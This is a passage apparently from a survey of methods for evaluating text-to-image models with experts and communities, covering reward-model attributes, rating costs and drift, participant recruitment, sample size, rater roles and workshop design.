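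Collins and colleagues then tested whether people would prefer the images that the direct model scored higher. They generated new images, scored them with the direct model and the 12-attribute model, and picked 194 pairs on which the two models' scores strongly disagreed. Three people judged each pair. They chose the image the direct model scored higher 25.6% of the time and the image the attribute model scored higher 24.9% of the time. They were unsure the remaining 49.5% of the time, so the direct model no longer had an advantage.

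People were often even less sure about single attributes. They answered "unsure" 31% of the time when choosing the more distorted picture, 74% for the more chaotic one and 99% for the funnier one. Perhaps the pictures weren't funny, but the raters still spent time on a question from which the researchers learned almost nothing.

The attributes had not helped, possibly because PaLI's labels did not match what people see, the weighted sum was too simple, or the average over three purposes was a poor target. The attributes might also have been the wrong ones.

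**Experiment 2** tested the last possibility by making up a target. Collins and colleagues wrote a decision tree that called an image good or bad according to whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. PaLI supplied these labels too, so no human judgment was involved. The results depended on which attributes a reward model learned from:

| Attributes used | Result compared with the direct model |
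|---|---|
| The three in the decision tree | Better |
| Those three plus the other picture attributes | Better, but the extra attributes added little |
| Only attributes outside the tree | Much worse |

The first result is close to true by construction, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. If three attributes determine the verdict, learning those three should help. The last result is more informative, because a developer who picks attributes by guessing could easily end up in that position.

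This evidence about domain experts is indirect, because neither experiment involved any and both measured how well a model could predict an overall verdict. But an auditor benefits from knowing that a scan lacks contrast, even if that doesn't help predict how much radiologists like the scan. So the experiments don't show that detailed questions are useless in an audit, though they do suggest that a longer list helps little unless it includes the right questions.

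Some newer methods write fresh criteria for every prompt instead of using a fixed list. *RubricRL* (2025) does this automatically and trains image models on the results. Its model judge agreed with human annotators in 94.8% of the cases they checked. The annotators also looked for criteria with no basis in the prompt, which the method treats as hallucinations. That makes sense for ordinary prompts, but experts leave much unsaid. A radiologist who asks for a scan of pneumonia does not add that the heart should be on the correct side. Experts can add such requirements to a rubric themselves.

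### What the extra questions cost

Collins and colleagues also timed their raters. An overall choice between two images took 52.7 seconds on average. The eight picture attributes, each timed as a separate task, took 186.4 seconds in total. Ten hours of rating, or 36,000 seconds, would therefore buy:

| Questions about each pair of images | Seconds per pair | Pairs rated in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
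| One overall judgment | 52.7 | 683 |
| All eight attributes | 186.4 | 193 |
| Only the three in the decision tree | 59.7 | 603 |

Rating the full set of attributes takes about three and a half times as long as giving an overall judgment. A developer who knows which attributes matter can have raters score just three of them, which takes only slightly longer than the overall judgment.

A long form may take less time than these figures suggest, because someone who answers eight questions in a row has to study the pictures only once, while these raters started fresh on each question. Times also varied widely by question. Judging distortion took 56.1 seconds, longer than the overall judgment, while judging funniness took 12.8. But these were general questions for crowdworkers. An expert's time costs more, and looking for a small nodule in a stack of CT images probably takes longer than deciding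 which of two pictures is brighter.

### People's criteria change as they look

People often don't know all their criteria until they see what a model produces. A developer could ask experts beforehand what to put on the form, which would help but could still miss some of those criteria.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) named this problem "criteria drift". Nine software developers graded the output of a language model that picked out names from 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of mistake. They also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. One participant said, "it's hard to know until you see it." The participants had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they needed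 for grading.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared people's criteria before and after they saw a model's answers. Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people read a request to a language model and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then saw three answers and could revise their criteria or add new ones.

The experts put much of their professional knowledge, such as limits on added sugar, into the first list, which they wrote before seeing any answers. Reading the answers then prompted criteria they had not thought to write down. When one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, the dietitian added that the answer should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. The dietitians initially wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but after seeing answers they wrote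 an average of 4.2 such criteria each.

But seeing the answers also led experts, lay people and language models to write less useful criteria, which described whatever the answers happened to contain, such as bulleted lists or an encouraging tone. These criteria would not have exposed anything important that all three answers had left out. It is therefore worth asking experts what they want both before and after they see any output.

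Both of these studies concerned text. With images, people may also notice a fault without being able to name it. Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of cultural sensitivity, often felt that an image was inappropriate or inaccurate but struggled to explain why or suggest how to measure it. Some participants in Qadri and colleagues' workshops could say only that "there's a vibe". An interviewer can follow up on a remark like that or offer a second picture for comparison, while a form can only record a low score.

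### What forms do better than interviews

Forms take much less time than interviews. In the ten hours it would take to collect 683 overall judgments with forms, researchers could hold about thirteen interview sessions as long as those in the CT study. Participants would see only a few dozen scans in total, and the researchers would still have to transcribe and analyse the recordings.

Forms also allow a fair comparison between models, because every model gets the same prompts and questions. If one radiologist tested one model on contrast and another tested a second model on rib fractures, nobody could say which model was better. Other researchers can also repeat a form-based test with the same images and questions, which is harder with interviews because no two interviews go quite the same way.

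However, people may give different answers when a test is repeated. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers score the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. On a scale of 0 to 10, one person's score would have to change by more than 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. But the researchers' priorities, such as the weight they gave to originality or feasibility, stayed stable. If the same is true of people judging images, experts' priorities are more dependable than any single score they give.

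The type of question matters too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models and pick a winner, call a tie or vote that both are bad. The study included only models that had not changed during the period. For fourteen pairs of models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when voters picked a winner, the stronger model won just as often throughout 2024.

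The voters had apparently become harder to please as better models appeared, but they still ranked the old ones in the same order. Image models have also improved quickly, so a score of 4 out of 5 from last year may not mean the same as a 4 today. Asking raters to choose between two images is probably safer for comparisons over time. Another option is to repeat some old images in every round of rating and use them to correct for the drift. When Chen and colleagues estimated the drift in votes on other models and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19.

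In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) studied Stable Diffusion through a structured task and interviews. They generated 50 images for the prompt "a front-facing photo of a person" and had 133 crowdworkers choose 20 of them and arrange these in a diamond, with the image closest to their expectations at the top. They also computed how similar each image was to the other 49, to find the model's most typical images.

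The two orders were very different. The picture that crowdworkers most often put in the top two rows ranked 40th of 50 for typicality. The third most typical picture appeared in 74 diamonds and was in one of the bottom two rows in 55 of them. The rankings were therefore good evidence that the model's representation of a person differed from people's expectations, but they did not show why.

The reasons came from interviews with 14 Stable Diffusion users, who arranged images generated from prompts about their own gender, nationality or both, and explained their choices. A woman from Bangladesh saw no women among the pictures of a "person from Bangladesh", and nobody who looked like her Indigenous community among the pictures of women. A woman from Venezuela was furious that 8 of the 50 pictures of Venezuelan women were black squares, which the software displays in place of pictures its filter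 flags as too sexual. Crowdworkers would probably have left the squares out of their twenty, so the researchers would not have learned about them.

The interviewees saw pictures of their own identities, while the crowdworkers saw pictures of a generic person. Part of the reason the interviews revealed more than the crowdworkers' rankings may therefore be the prompts rather than the method.

Ghosh and colleagues then checked two of the interviewees' remarks using computed similarity scores between pictures. One interviewee had described the pictures of nonbinary people as "women-lite". The scores supported this, since those pictures scored 0.64 to 0.78 against pictures of women and only 0.38 to 0.46 against pictures of men. The Venezuelan interviewee had complained that the women in her pictures all had the same nose. Ghosh and colleagues took similarity scores of 0.62 to 0.79 within that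 set as confirmation. But the pictures of a generic person scored 0.67 to 0.83, so by this measure the Venezuelan women were no more alike than the people in the generic set.

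## Choosing whom to ask, and how many

Recruitment limits what a study can find. Ghosh and colleagues learned about the black squares because one of their interviewees was a woman from Venezuela. If they had instead interviewed 14 people from other countries, they would probably have missed the fault.

### Start from what the images are for

One way to decide whom to recruit is to list the intended uses of the images. For each use, the researchers then ask who would make the images, who would look at them and who would live with the consequences. Three invented uses might give this list:

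| Use | Who makes the images | Who looks at them | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest scans for a lecture | Radiology lecturer | Students and trainees | Patients whose scans they later read |
| Plates for a bird guide | Editor | Birdwatchers | Scientists who rely on their sightings |
| Pictures for a leaflet about blindness | Charity staff | Parents and employers | Blind people |

The last column is the easiest to neglect. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved outsiders in their design or development. Most recruited either future users of the system or people who supplied and labelled data. One project, which built a tool for healthcare workers, left out patients because they were hard to engage and less directly connected to the tool.

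Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers about how they had recruited participants. One regretted leaving out a group of stakeholders and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. But including them could have added years to the project, partly because it would have required ethics approval.

People in the last column may need a different task from the others. A patient, for example, could say whether hospitals should tell patients that their doctors trained on generated scans.

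### Beginners and experienced practitioners

The people who would benefit most from generated images are often the least able to spot errors in them. For example, a trainee who has never seen a rare disease would gain the most from a generated image of it, but can't compare that image with a real case they remember.

In the radiology study, neither student mentioned missing or invented findings, so results from students alone might have suggested that the model had no such problem. Asking only senior radiologists would have left out R9, the trainee who doubted their own skill when they couldn't find a pneumothorax.

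It is therefore best to have both groups look at the same images. If a senior radiologist had confirmed that R9's scan contained no pneumothorax, the researchers would have known that the model had left it out and that a trainee might take the blame for the omission. If the pneumothorax had been there, they would have learned only that a trainee could overlook it. The senior radiologist doesn't need to attend the session, since reviewing a dozen saved scans afterwards would be enough.

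### Training and lived experience

Professional training and lived experience often give people different knowledge of the same subject. In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, for example, Tang, Li and Wu (2026) point out that the people who label recordings of stuttered speech are usually crowdworkers or clinically trained listeners who don't stutter. The researchers worked with people who stutter to write new labelling guidelines.

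*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) gives an example from image generation. Blind people in Kenya want a braille display to look right, which a braille teacher from anywhere could check. They also want pictures of blind students in education and careers. A braille teacher from another country might not know the reason, which is that many people in Kenya see little point in educating blind children when their job prospects are poor.

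Lived experience has limits too. Someone who has been blind from birth may never have learned braille, and one Kenyan's experience of school may differ greatly from another's. A study of pictures of blind people should therefore include both kinds of expert and record which kind each participant is, so readers can tell where a criticism came from.

### Two ways to find participants

In snowball sampling, researchers ask each participant to suggest others. It is quick, and it reaches people who would ignore an email from a stranger. But it leaves out people nobody in the network knows, and colleagues who trained together may overlook the same things.

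In purposive sampling, researchers decide beforehand which kinds of people they need, such as radiologists from both large and small hospitals, and recruit until they have some of each. This gives more variety, but only in the characteristics they thought of. If they did not consider how often radiologists use contrast dye, for example, they might recruit only those who rarely do.

Neither method gives a random sample, so neither shows how common a view is in the whole profession.

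Researchers often settle for the people they can reach. All five of Kim and colleagues' interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. Cold calls had mixed results, and one interviewee described a colleague who emailed dozens of local nonprofits without finding a partner. Another interviewee sent cold emails anyway, because "if you stay too close to home" you keep hearing from people with the same interests.

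Recruiting through a professional network can leave some groups out. *Search, reuse and sharing of research data in materials science and engineering* aimed for a purposive sample but had trouble recruiting. Its participants covered every career stage but not both genders, because there were few women in the field or in the professional network it used.

The two methods work well together. Researchers can list the kinds of people they need, then ask several unconnected contacts to suggest candidates of each kind. They should also report how they found people, which many of the 37 projects did not do in enough detail.

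### What recruiting beyond the major cities added

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, looked for failures of text-to-image models by recruiting people whom most tests leave out. They signed contracts with universities in Mangalore and Phagwara in India, Kano in Nigeria and Cape Coast in Ghana. None of these cities is a national capital, and the researchers avoided India's largest cities.

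Each university could recruit up to 200 students and 15 supervising staff, with a target of 5,000 prompts over 12 weeks. The students attended workshops about harm from AI and discussed local symbols that a model might get wrong. Supervisors then gave them daily guidance and checked what they submitted.

The students reported 26,139 images as harmful and explained what was wrong with each. Many of the problems would be invisible to an outsider:

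- A man in Ghana waves with his left hand, which people there frown upon.
- Ga fishermen in Ghana go out on a Tuesday, which is taboo.
- A child in India greets an older person with a handshake, where the participant had expected the child to touch the elder's feet.
- A monitor lizard sits inside an Indian house, which a participant from Karnataka considered a very bad omen.

An automatic safety filter, which looked for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, passed 55.5% of the reported images as safe.

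Rastogi and colleagues compared their collection with an earlier one from Adversarial Nibbler, an open online challenge that used the same interface and drew an estimated 57% of its participants from North America. Only 83 prompts appeared in both collections. The local collection covered more languages and had more references to food, places, rituals and social life. But a larger share of the online challenge's prompts had some cultural reference (74% against 58%), so local recruitment broadened the range of references without making them more frequent.

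The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from location. The students had workshops and supervisors, and the researchers encouraged them to draw on local life and discouraged generic prompts. The comparison also included no group from Delhi or Accra, so nobody knows what students there would have found with the same support.

All the participants were students, so they were younger and better educated than most people around them. They also worked with English materials and with models that are now old, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The collection is good evidence of what these students considered a failure, but it can't show how often current models fail.

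A large number of reports can also come from very few people. Much of the online collection was nothing like the students' prompts, and most of that part came from one participant.

### How many people are enough?

Researchers often report that they stopped interviewing at saturation, the point where further interviews add little or nothing new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) reviews the evidence on when this happens. In one study of 60 interviews, 70% of the 114 themes had appeared after six interviews and 92% after twelve. In a study across several cultures, fewer than 16 interviews were enough at each site, but finding the themes the sites had in common took 20 to 40 interviews.

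If such percentages use the number of themes found up to the last interview as the total, every study reaches 100% when it stops, even if it stopped too soon.

Guest and colleagues therefore compare the latest interviews with the earliest ones. Suppose six prompting sessions bring out 20 concerns, and the next three add one more. The new information is 1/20, or 5%. This meets the looser of their two thresholds (5% or less) but not the stricter one (no new information). Researchers can make this check while they are still recruiting, but should choose the threshold before they start.

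Others judge a sample by its information power. The more relevant information each participant holds, the fewer participants a study needs. A smaller sample will do if the study has a narrow aim, participants who closely fit the question, an established theory to build on, rich conversations and an analysis that doesn't need to compare many cases. *Expatriate Nurses' Experiences of Psychological Safety and Cultural Adaptation* justifies its 17 participants in this way. But these criteria are matters of judgment and don't produce a number, so researchers can defend almost any sample afterwards.

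As a rough guide, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives 9 to 20 interviews as typical for a homogeneous group. The nine people in the radiology sessions were at three levels of training, so they were not a homogeneous group.

### The chance of missing something

A simple formula shows how easily a small study can miss an issue. Suppose that a share p of all experts would raise the issue if they took part. One randomly chosen expert fails to raise it with probability 1 − p, and n experts all fail to raise it with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

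Chance that at least one expert raises it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a third of experts would raise the issue, five participants all miss it with probability (2/3)^5, or about 13%, which leaves an 87% chance of hearing about it. Rarer concerns need many more people:

| Share of experts who would raise the issue | Chance with 5 people | Chance with 9 people | People needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
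| 1 in 3 | 87% | 97% | 6 |
| 1 in 9 | 45% | 65% | 20 |
| 1 in 20 | 23% | 37% | 45 |

Hearing about an issue from one person may not be enough, because that person could be mistaken. Guest and colleagues cite a calculation that 29 participants are needed for an 80% chance of hearing a theme from at least two of them, if 10% of people share it. The formula above gives 16 for hearing it from at least one.

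The formula assumes a random sample in which each person's answer is independent of the others. Real studies rarely meet these conditions. If five radiologists from one department would either all raise an issue or all miss it, asking all five leaves the chance of hearing about it at 33%, the same as asking one, instead of raising it to 87%.

It also assumes that p is the same for everyone. An issue that a third of participants would raise might be one that every radiologist notices and no trainee does. In that case, recruiting five more trainees would not reveal it. In a prompting session, p also depends on what each person asks the model to generate.

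The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows p beforehand. Estimating it from the results is likely to overstate it, because the estimate can only use issues that the study found, and the ones it missed are likely to be rarer. For example, three of the nine participants in the radiology sessions raised the lack of contrast. If p is 1/3, the formula gives 97%, but the chance of finding a rarer issue is lower.

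Suppose that a model has 20 faults and that one expert in nine would raise each of them. Nine experts would find about 13 of the faults. An average of about 1.5 experts would mention each of those, so the researchers would estimate p at 1.5/9, or 0.17, when it is really 0.11. With that estimate, the formula gives the share of faults found as 81%, when it is really 65%.

The formula is therefore most useful for planning, with a deliberately low guess for p. A developer who can run only nine sessions can see that a concern shared by one expert in 20 will probably not come up. Because experts differ, it also makes sense to recruit in rounds. After five or six sessions, researchers can check who has raised what and choose the next participants from the groups they have heard least from.

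### Whom does an expert speak for?

A radiologist who rejects a scan, or a wheelchair user who objects to a picture, may be expressing a personal preference or a view that their peers share. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such judgments when they conflict with the developer's.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, discusses the question for language models, which developers often train on people's ratings of their answers. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have, which also apply to people who judge images:

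- **Extension:** raters stand in for the developers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. If the developers disagree with a rating, they can simply overrule it.
- **Evidence:** raters know something that the developers don't. It could be a fact, such as whether a lung has collapsed, or it could be what a community thinks.
- **Authority:** raters have a right to decide because they represent the people affected. Their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks it is mistaken.

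The role affects whom to recruit and how to treat disagreement:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Someone has misread the developers' wishes |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Someone is probably wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A cross-section of the community, or people who know its views well | The community is divided, which is itself a finding |
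| Authority | A random, representative group | The group needs a fair way to decide, such as a vote |

Coyne argues that, to learn facts about harm, having a diverse group matters more than having a proportionally representative one, because people in different positions notice different harms. A survey of a community's views should instead match the community's make-up.

One radiologist's judgment can be good evidence about a scan without representing the views of radiologists in general. The two radiologists who tested MedSyn2, for example, disagreed even about real scans.

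Authority is harder to establish. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has any authority just from being a rater, and argues that for a group to have authority, it must be representative and the developer must agree to be bound by it. *Measuring Preferred Representation* instead relies on one designated lead from each community, whose authority comes from earlier work to build agreement among the community's members.

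Developers can also overstate how much authority they gave their raters. OpenAI screened the raters for one of its early language models partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. That is reasonable if the raters' job is to extend the researchers' judgment. But if a developer chose disabled raters the same way and then announced that disabled people had approved its pictures, it would be shifting responsibility onto people who had no real say, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

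Coyne advises separating the questions and choosing a role for each. In a picture of a blind student, the accuracy of the braille display is a question of fact, but it is up to blind people whether they want to appear that way. The wording should make the role clear. "Would you use this scan in a lecture?" is a question about the expert's own view, while "Would most radiologists call this effusion small?" is about the profession.

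Asking people for ratings does not necessarily give them any influence. Gillian Diebold and Guoxiong Tan (2026) examine when data annotation counts as participation. According to *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, their answer depends on whether people have authority over how the problem is framed, for example by defining the categories. Rating an image on several scales would not count if researchers had chosen the scales.

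A feedback form does not count as participation by this test, however many experts fill it in. Exploratory prompting comes closer because participants choose what to test, but the researchers usually still decide how to group the findings and what to do about them. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) lists other ways people could take part, such as resolving disagreements and deciding how others may use the data. It also recommends letting participants choose how involved they want to be, since not everyone has time to help run a study.

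A study can be useful without being participatory. If a radiologist reports that a rib is missing, the finding is the same no matter who wrote the question. Whether the study was participatory matters when a developer says that a community helped set the standard.

### Pay, time and access

Pay affects who can afford to take part. In the PLACES project, funding averaged $120 to $150 per participant or supervisor. The Indian universities paid participants a fixed amount and set weekly quotas, while those in Nigeria and Ghana paid per prompt and offered extras such as certificates or internet data. Paying per prompt suits people with irregular hours, but it rewards quick, repetitive prompts over slow, careful ones. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that when a charity or patient group helps find participants, its staff need to be paid too.

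Flexible hours and online sessions help busy people join, but online sessions exclude people without a good internet connection. Language can also be a barrier. The PLACES students could write prompts in any language, but their training was in English, which may have led them to use English more.

Some participants need another way to examine the images. A blind participant might rely on a written description, but whoever writes it decides which details to mention. Letting the participant ask questions about the picture helps, as does recording the answers with the participant's verdict.

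### Distressing images

Image models can produce disturbing pictures even from harmless prompts, so participants need a warning before they agree to take part, but recruitment notices may not include one. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) studies how task designers disclose, or fail to disclose, the risk of distressing content. It begins with a task advertised as "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and briefly described as reading online chats and labelling their emotional tone.

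PLACES participants were looking for harmful images, so the risk was high. The researchers warned them, let them leave at any time without penalty, and advised them to work in short stretches and take frequent breaks. In Punjab, the budget also covered a counsellor, whom about 39% of the students used.

Professional experience doesn't prepare all experts equally for upsetting images. A radiologist sees injuries every day, but a person of short stature may find it much more upsetting to see a model draw people like them with deformed bodies. The community scorers study removed such images before the community leads rated the rest, so it could not establish how well its automatic scorers would handle the worst images.

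When participants write their own prompts, nobody can screen the images in advance. Researchers can blur each new image until the participant chooses to see it. Alternatively, the interviewer can look first and describe anything disturbing, so the participant can report the fault without viewing it.

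## Running the session

Before the first session, the facilitator has to decide who writes the prompts, how many models to show, how much guidance to give, and whether participants work alone or together. Researchers have tried most of these options, but seldom in a way that allows a fair comparison.

### Ready-made images or live prompts

Ready-made images suit questions that the researchers already have. Nobody has to wait for them, and everyone sees the same pictures, so experts who disagree are judging the same images. Live prompting shows what people would ask a model for and lets them follow up on anything unexpected, as R3 did in the radiology study after noticing the lack of contrast dye.

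The main drawback of live prompting is the time it takes. Suppose a session has 25 minutes for prompting and people discuss each result for two minutes. If a scan takes three and a half minutes to generate, the session has time for only four scans. A model that generates an image in ten seconds allows about eleven, and a faster model would add hardly any because discussion already takes up most of the time.

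One remedy for slow image generation is to ask participants questions while they wait. *MIRAGE* (Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents a website that shows images from several models side by side. While the models run, participants answer questions about why they chose the prompt and what they expect to see. In a later study with the same website, several participants assumed the images had been ready all along. The questions are useful even when a model is fast, because people can misremember what they expected once they have seen the image.

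Another remedy is to collect prompts in advance. Qadri and colleagues asked participants for prompts about their own cultures before the workshops, and a researcher generated the images. Each participant commented on their own images before meeting the others. The participants still chose the subjects and nobody had to wait, but they couldn't immediately change a word and try again, so the workshops also included live prompting.

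### One model or several

Seeing images from several models side by side may change what people look for. In the *MIRAGE* pilot, five people entered the prompt "a fancy dinner party" and then two prompts of their own, for which they were encouraged to draw on their backgrounds. For each prompt, they first saw images from one model and said whether these matched their expectations. They then saw images from four models, including the first, and said whether they noticed anything they had missed.

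One participant asked for "an intern working in the city of Pittsburgh". In the first model's images, they noticed only that all the workers were outdoors. With all four models on screen, they saw that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes, while lighter-skinned workers wore office clothes and carried keyboards and notebooks. Participants who had expected images of a dinner party to show white men noticed that every table was long and rectangular, although round tables are common in Asian cultures. Three of the five said they inspected individual images when shown one model and looked at the whole set when shown four.

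*Seeing Twice* (Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to fifteen people, probably including the original five, since the same examples recur. Each model generated eight images, so participants went from looking at 8 images to 32. According to the abstract, most participants shifted from individual images to general patterns, but the findings name only four who reported this.

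Participants also began to describe the models as if they had personalities. They called one cartoonish and another colourful, and used these impressions to predict how each would respond to future prompts. Bilingual participants found that English prompts produced more accurate images than prompts in Portuguese or Chinese.

Neither study shows that the extra models caused the change. Participants also had four times as many images and a second chance to look, and the single model always came first. Showing a comparison group 32 images from one model would have separated the effect of more models from the effect of more images. For someone auditing a single model, a larger set from that model may work just as well. It also avoids having to work out which of the four models is responsible for a pattern.

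Looking at sets also has a drawback. One participant said that with more models they were "less likely to look at individual images". That helps people spot a pattern in who wears office clothes, but a radiologist looking for a tiny pocket of air in one scan needs to study that image closely. A sensible order is to discuss images one at a time first and show a grid near the end.

### Free exploration or guided structure

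People who explore freely tend to test what they already suspect. In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tried to widen the search with software. They began with five people who had audited AI systems before. Each spent five minutes inspecting 30 images from one prompt, then five minutes in which they also had a scene graph, a diagram of the objects in the images and their attributes. The participants said the graph worked like a checklist and helped them spot oddities they had missed, but three found it too dense to go through.

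The finished system, Vipera, uses a simpler, tree-shaped diagram. For pictures of a doctor, a user might add "gender" to the doctor branch. A language model then labels every image by gender, and a bar chart shows the totals. Vipera can also suggest new criteria, such as whether the doctor has a stethoscope, and new prompts, such as replacing "doctor" with "nurse".

Huang and colleagues tested the system with 20 students and 4 expert auditors. The experts knew about auditing AI and not necessarily about the subject of the images. Everyone audited the same image model, Stable Diffusion XL, using three of four versions of the software for 15 minutes each:

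| Version | Scene graph | AI suggestions | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | All 24, first |
| B | Yes | No | 12 people, second |
| C | No | Yes | The other 12, second |
| D (full Vipera) | Yes | Yes | All 24, last |

People used more criteria with any kind of guidance, and the most with the full system, but they bookmarked fewer images and charts as evidence. The number of bookmarks per prompt fell from 1.2 in versions A and B to 0.9 in C and 0.8 in D. Part of the drop may come from the fixed order of the versions, since a few participants said it was hard to find anything new after auditing the same model twice. Huang and colleagues kept the order fixed because they worried that people who had used the full system first would judge the simpler versions by what was missing.

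The AI suggestions made the work feel easier. Participants reported much lower mental demand with version C than with version A (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the scene graph alone brought no similar reduction. They also rated their performance higher with version C than with version A (p = 0.04 after correction). This second result is weaker than it looks because the reported p-values match one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

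The larger number of criteria should also be interpreted with care. The AI wrote 87% of those in version C and 78% in version D, so the count partly measures how often people accepted a suggestion. Some suggestions helped. One participant had criticised the pictures' quality and artistic style, and with the full system he also noticed that every picture showed its subject from the front. But when the software mislabelled images, only about half of the participants tried to correct it, and many ended up trusting the wrong labels.

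Two participants felt pressured by the scene graph, and one of them said it limited their freedom to work in their own way. One expert auditor said that if he had started with the AI suggestions, he would probably have relied on them and missed what he found by looking at the images.

In a session with domain experts, it is better to let them explore freely before guiding them. If the facilitator suggests contrast dye to a radiologist at the start, nobody can tell afterwards whether the radiologist would have raised it. The guided part needs no special software, since a printed list of things earlier participants tested would serve the same purpose.

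### Alone or in a group

Working with one person at a time lets a facilitator follow that person's reasoning from prompt to prompt. De Groote and Riccio (2026), in *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this with ten artists and other creative practitioners who used Stable Diffusion 3. Each participant first described a scene or identity they expected a model to get wrong, their ideal image of it, and what they thought the model would produce instead. They then generated up to ten images while saying aloud what they thought and felt, and were interviewed afterward. Thinking aloud captures first reactions that people may forget or explain away by the time of the interview.

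One artist asked for a realistic picture of a Japanese girl in a kimono and got one in the style of anime. The artist suspected that the word "kimono" was the cause and asked for "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" instead. The new picture was realistic, but the artist thought the girl looked Chinese or Vietnamese. Another participant added "Japanese" to a prompt about a female AI researcher, and the new picture showed darkness outside the office window. The participant connected this with a stereotype about overwork in Japan. With only one picture for each prompt, the darkness could also have been chance, and a few more pictures would have helped show whether the added word caused it.

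A third participant wanted a respectful picture of a religious figure but avoided the word "prophet" for fear of getting a caricature. A rating form would miss this because it only covers images that were generated.

Groups are more useful when the question is what a picture ought to show. Qadri and colleagues explain this by contrasting thin and thick evaluation, terms they adapt from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is that someone closed one eye, and a thick description adds what the wink meant to the people involved. A thin evaluation covers what anyone could observe, such as whether a famous tower has the right shape. In a thick evaluation, people who know a place say what the picture means to them and can argue about it.

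The workshops lasted about four hours each. Participants discussed the images they had already commented on alone, refined prompts together and then talked about how well the results represented them. The discussion sometimes filled gaps in participants' knowledge. In Pakistan, for example, one person described ten days of celebrations for the holiday Nauroz in Skardu, including contests to break each other's eggs. Another person, who had never heard of Nauroz being celebrated in Lahore or Karachi, might have rejected an accurate picture of it when working alone.

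The same group also disagreed on questions that no expert could settle by knowing more. They debated whether pictures of their cities should look clean or include electricity poles and stray cats, and whether women in traditional dress made the country look backward or simply showed how many women dress. Developers need to know that people are divided on such questions.

Each workshop lasted four hours, so the 37 participants spent almost 150 hours in total, not counting preparation. Qadri and colleagues accept that thick evaluation is slow and hard to scale, and they recommend using it alongside thin evaluation. Thin evaluation is enough for simple questions, such as whether a rib is broken.

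In *Back to the Communities*, Sarah Kiden and colleagues combined scores with discussion. The whole project involved 59 people from 19 countries. It began with a plan for a benchmark based on a list of cultural elements, such as food, clothing and festivals. In three online workshops with 34 people, participants with expertise in cultural studies warned against a universal test, and the researchers dropped the plan. They replaced it with six steps:

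1. Each evaluator writes a short statement about who they are and how they belong to the culture.
2. The group agrees on the prompts.
3. Each evaluator writes down what the image should and should not include.
4. Someone generates at least three images for each prompt.
5. Evaluators judge every image against their expectations, with scores and notes.
6. They discuss the results together.

Members of the research team and 16 other people tried this on 312 images of eight countries, which they generated with Google's Gemini. They scored how coherent each image was and how it made them feel, and marked whether it was stereotypical or demeaning. The statements from the first step then helped to interpret the disagreements:

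| Prompt | Judgments | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person in Switzerland | Two French-speaking Swiss gave 5 and 4 for coherence, a German-speaking Swiss gave 1 | The clothes were Bavarian, which the German speaker was more likely to recognise |
| A person in Nigeria | Two men did not find it demeaning, a woman did | She was also the only one of the three living in Nigeria |
| A person in Incheon Songdo, South Korea | The youngest evaluator found it demeaning, two people aged 57 did not | Younger people may be more sensitive to pressure about looks, here double eyelids |

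The statements and notes show that the picture depicted the wrong country and that only one of the three people noticed. The average of the Swiss scores, 3.3, would suggest only that the picture was mediocre.

The discussions also revealed what the scores missed. Irish evaluators gave fairly positive emotional scores to pictures of families, but then pointed out how many of these contained alcohol. They had laughed about it, which may explain the scores. Swiss evaluators called every picture of their country stereotypical but none demeaning, because the stereotypes matched the idealised image that Switzerland promotes to tourists.

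Each country had only three or four evaluators, so the reasons in the table are guesses. The researchers had also rated the images themselves before leading the discussions, and may have steered the conversation without meaning to. But they were right to have people form their own judgments before hearing anyone else's, as in the South Asian workshops. This matters even more when a group mixes trainees and senior staff, since a trainee may not want to contradict the boss.

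### What architects and illustrators cared about

People in other visual professions also care about things that a standard form leaves out. In *Architecture inside the mirage*, Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026) gave five image generators 30 prompts about architectural styles and details, and collected four images per prompt from each generator. Two architectural historians on the team judged whether each of the 600 images was accurate, considering its proportions, ornament, structural plausibility and faithfulness to the period. On average, they judged 42% of the images accurate.

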